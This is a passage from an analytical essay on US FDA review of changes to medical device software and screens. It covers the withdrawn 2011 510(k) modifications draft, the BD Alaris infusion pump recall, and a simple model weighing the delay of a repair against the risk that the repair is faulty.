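All three surveys are more than a decade old and concern filing in general. To show that the rules keep safer screens out of hospitals, researchers would have to count the updates that makers postponed, bundled with others or dropped. The European Commission, a less partial source, found that costs were often out of proportion to the risk, but it evaluated the device rules as a whole.

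### The draft that Congress withdrew

The biggest political fight over this burden began in July 2011, when FDA proposed to replace its 1997 guidance on changes to 510(k) devices. In a law firm's blog post, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance, “510(k) Device Modifications”*, Newberger (2011) compared the two texts. She found many changes that makers could document in their own files under the 1997 guidance but would have to submit to FDA under the draft, and none that would go from submission to documentation.

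Under the draft, most changes to how a device receives, transmits or displays data would have needed a new 510(k). One example was diagnostic software adapted to show its images on a handheld device, where a small screen might hide details. McGuireWoods' *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Modifications Requiring 510(k) Submissions* (2011) includes another, a device that showed only a picture of blood flow and begins to show measurements beside it. Both changes could mislead a doctor. But the draft would probably also have covered the swallowed camera that shows four images instead of two, a change FDA now lets the maker document in its own files without a new 510(k).

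AdvaMed, the largest US association of device makers, warned that submissions would rise by 300 to 500%. In the trade press, FDAnews' *Guidance Threatens Huge Jump In 510(k) Filings, AdvaMed Warns* (2011) applied the forecast to all 510(k)s, while Clinica's *Industry expresses concern over US FDA guideline on device changes* applied it only to those for modified devices.

Suppose FDA receives 4,000 filings a year, about as many as in 2025, and, for illustration, that 1,000 of them are for modified devices. The total would rise to between 16,000 and 24,000 on the first reading, and to between 7,000 and 9,000, roughly double, on the second. AdvaMed's members would have paid for the extra filings. Nobody could check the forecast because the draft never took effect.

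Jeffrey Shuren, who ran FDA's device centre, said the agency had not intended to force more filings and would issue a revised draft, according to The Gray Sheet's *CDRH Plans To Redraft Maligned 510(k) Modifications Proposal*. Before the agency issued one, Congress ordered it in July 2012 to withdraw the existing draft, keep using the 1997 guidance, and report to Congress before issuing a new draft.

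*In Major Victory for Industry, FDA says Existing 510(k) Guidance to Remain* (Gaffney, 2014) describes a report in which FDA acknowledged that patient and consumer groups had generally wanted stricter notification rules, but concluded that the 1997 guidance was a solid foundation and should stay mostly unchanged. FDA promised clearer definitions, more examples and separate guidance on software.

In August 2016 FDA published new drafts that kept the older flowcharts, according to Morgan Lewis' *10 Key Takeaways from FDA's Draft Guidance on 510(k) Modifications*. Manufacturers and industry groups still asked for changes and more clarity, Mezher (2016) reports in *Industry Groups Call for Clarity in New 510(k) Device Modifications Guidance*. FDA published the final versions in October 2017. For six years after FDA first tried to replace the old guidance, manufacturers had used that document,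 which predates smartphones, to decide whether to file for a new touchscreen.

Industry won the argument about cost, but neither side had measured the effect on safety. AdvaMed could calculate the cost of extra filings, while FDA had no estimate of how many harmful changes those filings would have caught. AdvaMed doubted that there was a real problem to solve, according to RAPS's *AdvaMed Outlines Wishlist for New Changes to 510(k)*, but the record of one infusion pump suggests that there was.

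### BD Alaris

The Alaris system is a modular infusion pump with one bedside unit that controls up to four modules. Becton, Dickinson and Company (BD) acquired it in 2015, and by 2023 most US hospitals used it, according to BD (2023). Most of what outsiders know about the company's decisions comes from *In the Matter of Becton, Dickinson and Company* (2024), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors. BD settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

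In 2016 BD's regulatory specialists concluded that the software had changed so much that the pump needed a new 510(k). The order does not list the changes, so it is unclear how many affected the screen. BD began a filing that June but soon found that it lacked records FDA would require, including records of how the software had changed. Assembling them would have delayed new features, so in October 2017 BD filed for only some of the features. FDA asked for information on the earlier changes before it would begin its full review, and BD withdrew the filing in June 2018 but kept selling the pump.

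Two safety repairs stalled with that filing. The low-battery alarm sometimes failed on unplugged pumps, so a pump could shut down during an infusion without warning. BD told hospitals about this in November 2016 and included a software fix, which needed clearance, in the 2017 filing. The other fault produced error codes that could delay or interrupt an infusion. BD eventually judged that the two faults were potentially associated with 24 serious injuries and no deaths, while Alaris pumps delivered about 2.7 billion infusions. That is about one serious injury per 110 million infusions, though hospitals may not have reported every case.

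In August 2019 FDA also objected that the pump's end-of-infusion alarm was too quiet and had only medium priority, so a nurse might respond late when a critical drug ran out. BD answered in October with a plan to fix most of its known software faults within months and file for clearance a year or more later. By then BD had listed hundreds of faults, and its own experts had put 37 in the category with the greatest potential harm. BD had still judged the pump safe to use, but FDA disagreed with how it had assessed the risk.

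FDA's team rejected the plan on October 31. BD stopped shipping the pump, then resumed in December with software that left out the repairs the company thought needed clearance. When FDA learned of this in January 2020 and objected, BD stopped shipping again.

The recall followed on February 4, 2020. It covered 774,000 devices in the United States, according to MedTech Dive, and FDA put it in Class I. BD listed five problems, four of which concerned alarms or programming, including use errors when nurses entered custom drug concentrations. MedTech Dive reports 55 injuries and one death, which is higher than the SEC's figures, which cover only the two older faults. A report of an injury does not establish that the pump caused it.

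After that, BD sold Alaris only to existing customers, and only in cases of medical necessity. FDA received the new 510(k) on April 23, 2021 and cleared it on July 21, 2023, 27 months later. But in July 2021, in an announcement that FDA posted, BD (2021) said it would begin repairing the pumps that hospitals already had by installing the new software "under FDA guidance", and told customers that FDA had not reviewed or cleared it.

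Critics of premarket review can point to BD's low-battery alarm. BD was preparing a fix in November 2016, but hospitals could not start getting the software until four years and eight months later. The interim version of December 2019 is stronger evidence against the rule, because BD left out important alarm repairs and shipped the ones that needed no permission.

Defenders of review can reply that BD spent little of that time waiting for FDA. The agency had the first filing for about eight months, and had held the second for three months when the field repairs began. For most of the other 45 months, BD either lacked records or had not filed. US quality rules already required BD to document each software change, so a company that had done so could have filed in 2016. The SEC also found that BD's managers had learned that the Alaris unit had a strategy of avoiding FDA and 510(k)s.

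The defence is stronger for the delay to the repairs than for the final review. FDA's public record gives only the dates of receipt and decision, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 27 months BD spent answering questions. For most of that time, hospitals were running software that FDA had let BD install but had not cleared. If the software was safe enough for pumps already in use, it is hard to see what patients gained from keeping it off new pumps, unless FDA doubted the hardware changes in the same filing. The ban on sales did, however, give BD a strong reason to finish the work.

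Both sides can agree the case shows that undocumented changes accumulate and that each one makes the next filing harder. A maker that avoids small filings may therefore end up unable to make an urgent one. When BD asked in October 2019 whether it could file for only the most important safety fixes, FDA refused to clear the device "piecemeal".

### How long a repair can wait

Sometimes a manufacturer has a fix for a user interface ready and fully documented, and the review is the only step left before release. The choice is then between the harm the old interface will cause during the review and the harm a faulty fix might cause if released without one.

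The numbers in this example are invented. A confusing screen causes two serious events a month, and a review takes three months, so six events occur while patients wait for the repair. If the repair is faulty, it will cause 40 events before the maker notices and withdraws it. Assume that a review would certainly catch the fault and that the maker would correct it within the same three months. The expected number of events from releasing the repair at once is 40 multiplied by the chance that it is faulty. That equals six when the chance is 6/40, or 15%. Waiting reduces the expected number of events only if the chance of a faulty repair is higher than that.

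Let *r* be the number of events per month on the old screen, *t* the length of the review in months, *D* the number of events a faulty repair would cause, and *c* the chance that review catches the fault. Waiting for review prevents more events than it allows when the chance of a faulty repair exceeds *rt*/(*cD*). The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Events while waiting | Waiting pays if the chance of a faulty repair exceeds |
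|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6 | 15% |
| Review catches only half of faulty repairs | 6 | 30% |
| Review takes five months, about the average for hospital devices | 10 | 25% |
| Review takes one month | 2 | 5% |
| A warning letter halves the events on the old screen | 3 | 7.5% |
| Review takes 27 months, as for Alaris | 54 | Never |

Nobody knows how likely a repair to a medical screen is to be faulty. If the rate of bad software changes in the 1990s was one in ten or lower, an ordinary repair in the invented case should be released immediately. But that rate includes only changes bad enough for a recall, and a repair to an alarm may be riskier than the average change, as Baxter's was.

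The result also depends heavily on how soon people notice a bad repair. Nurses could hear Baxter's false alarms and complain about them, but a pump that displays the right dose and delivers the wrong one could injure many more patients before anyone suspected it. *D* would then be larger, and review would be worth more.

If an update repairs nothing, *r* is zero and waiting injures nobody. The maker loses money and users wait for a convenience, but even a small chance of catching a dangerous fault may justify both. Review therefore does more harm when it delays a fix for a known danger than when it delays a new feature. FDA's rule on intent, which usually requires a filing for changes meant to significantly improve safety, does not account for this difference.

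### Ways to shorten the wait

FDA and makers have several ways to protect patients in the meantime. The cheapest is a warning. BD wrote to hospitals about the battery alarm and the error codes years before it could install a repair. FDA's *Correction Alert* describes another Alaris recall of the most serious class, in which the remedy was a change to the instructions and hospitals kept the pumps.

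A letter works only if it reaches the nurse who is programming the pump and she remembers it. At Edmonton, two nurses seemed not to read even a brightly coloured new label. The table's assumption that a letter halves the number of events is generous unless a maker has evidence for it. Warnings work better when people need to take one simple action, such as keeping the pump plugged in, than when they have to interpret a confusing screen correctly every time.

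FDA can also let a maker repair devices in hospitals before clearance, as it did with BD's Alaris pumps in 2021. Patients get the repair sooner but lose the main benefit of advance review, because any fault in the repair reaches them before the review is finished. The review can still help find the fault sooner. ICU Medical received a warning letter for releasing uncleared pump software after a recall, but BD had a complete filing under review and said it was acting under FDA's guidance. A maker that wants to release a repair quickly therefore has good reason to speak to FDA first.

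The third option is the Special 510(k), which FDA aims to decide within 30 days. In the invented case, that would reduce the number of events resulting from the wait to two. It suits a change that the maker can test by established methods and summarise briefly. A new alarm threshold may qualify more easily than a new layout, because a reviewer can check a threshold against a number but has to interpret a usability test. The Special 510(k) is of little use to a maker whose device now differs greatly from the version FDA last cleared.

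These remedies weaken the objection about delay but do not fully answer it. FDA's *Becton Dickinson (BD) CareFusion 303 Inc. Recalls Alaris™ Syringe and Alaris™ PCA* describes a recall of replacement kits for the clamp that holds the syringe in some Alaris modules. Hospitals had to keep using the affected kits, despite the known fault, until BD released a redesign that FDA had cleared.

### Signs of a disproportionate requirement

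A requirement is probably excessive if the change cannot affect a critical task. The maker can test this by assuming that users misread, miss or lose the changed part, and asking whether any patient could then get the wrong treatment or none. A new logo passes unless it covers a reading. The Lumify registration prompt would have failed, because a crew that cannot get past it cannot scan. In the US, most changes that pass are already just documented in the maker's files, so the excessive requirements are mainly those that apply regardless of what the changed part does. For example, European guidance on older devices treats any change in alarm handling as significant, even if the alarm doesn't guard against anything serious.

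The burden is also hard to justify if the evidence a regulator asks for could not reveal the harm it is concerned about. If the only concern is a slip that one nurse in a thousand would make, a test with 15 nurses will almost certainly miss it, and the maker will have paid for a result that gives almost no evidence about whether the screen is safe. Testing whether nurses notice a planted error, limiting the dose or monitoring the device closely after release would protect patients better. The same test may be worth its cost if the concern is a misleading menu, which could confuse several of the 15 nurses.

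A delay that prolongs a known hazard deserves the most suspicion, because the maker's complaint files show the harm. The maker and FDA can estimate *r* from those reports and *t* from recent review times, then calculate how likely a faulty repair would have to be to justify waiting. If that probability is 50%, and the maker has tested both the screen it meant to change and the ones it did not, FDA would need a specific reason to hold the repair back. Hospitals under-report events, so waiting probably causes more harm than the files suggest. A maker could exaggerate the danger of its old screen to get an update out quickly, but it would have to make that claim in writing to FDA, which orders recalls.

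A small change should not require a review of the whole device. An older European pump faces that burden when a new display format means it needs full certification, however good the display is. Alaris is a harder case because BD had created its own backlog, and a reviewer could not easily judge one repair in software whose other changes nobody had fully documented. That reason for refusing to review a repair on its own does not apply when the records and clearance for the rest of the device are up to date.
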